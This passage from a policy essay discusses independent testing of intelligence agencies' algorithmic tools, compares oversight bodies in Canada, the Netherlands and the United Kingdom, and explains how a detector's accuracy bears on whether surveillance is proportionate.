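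No one in the table combines full access, the right skills and the power to stop a system with independence from the agency that wants it. The operational testers in the Air Force's traditional scheme for aircraft came closer, because a system that failed their test went back to the developers. Congress could create something similar for the riskiest intelligence tools without a new body. It could require cleared testers from a second agency to examine each tool, and bar its use until the head of the agency that wants it has answered their report in writing. Two agencies that swapped roles every year might go easy on each other, so a third agency should choose the pairs.

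### Overseers in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Some other countries have watchdogs outside the intelligence agencies. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can see almost everything the agencies hold, apart from cabinet secrets. It publishes unclassified reports, but its recommendations do not bind the agencies. In the Netherlands, before the agencies use certain intrusive powers, a review board known as TIB rules on whether ministers approved them lawfully. A separate committee, CTIVD, reviews operations and publishes reports. The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires judicial commissioners to approve many surveillance warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases.

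These bodies have some of the powers that the American checkers lack, but they use them mainly to decide whether surveillance is lawful, which does not routinely require knowing whether a model works. A legal review can find that an agency collected phone records lawfully without determining whether the program that searches them picks out the right people.

The legal question can still depend on accuracy, because British commissioners have to consider whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An agency might ask to monitor people because a detector like SKYNET's has flagged their phones. If only one flagged phone in 89 belongs to a courier, the commissioner has to weigh the intrusion on 88 other people for each courier, and may well ask for further grounds for suspicion first. If one in two does, the request is much easier to justify. The 2016 act provides for a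 panel of technical advisers who could explain such a figure to the commissioners, but someone would first have to measure it on a random sample of flagged phones.
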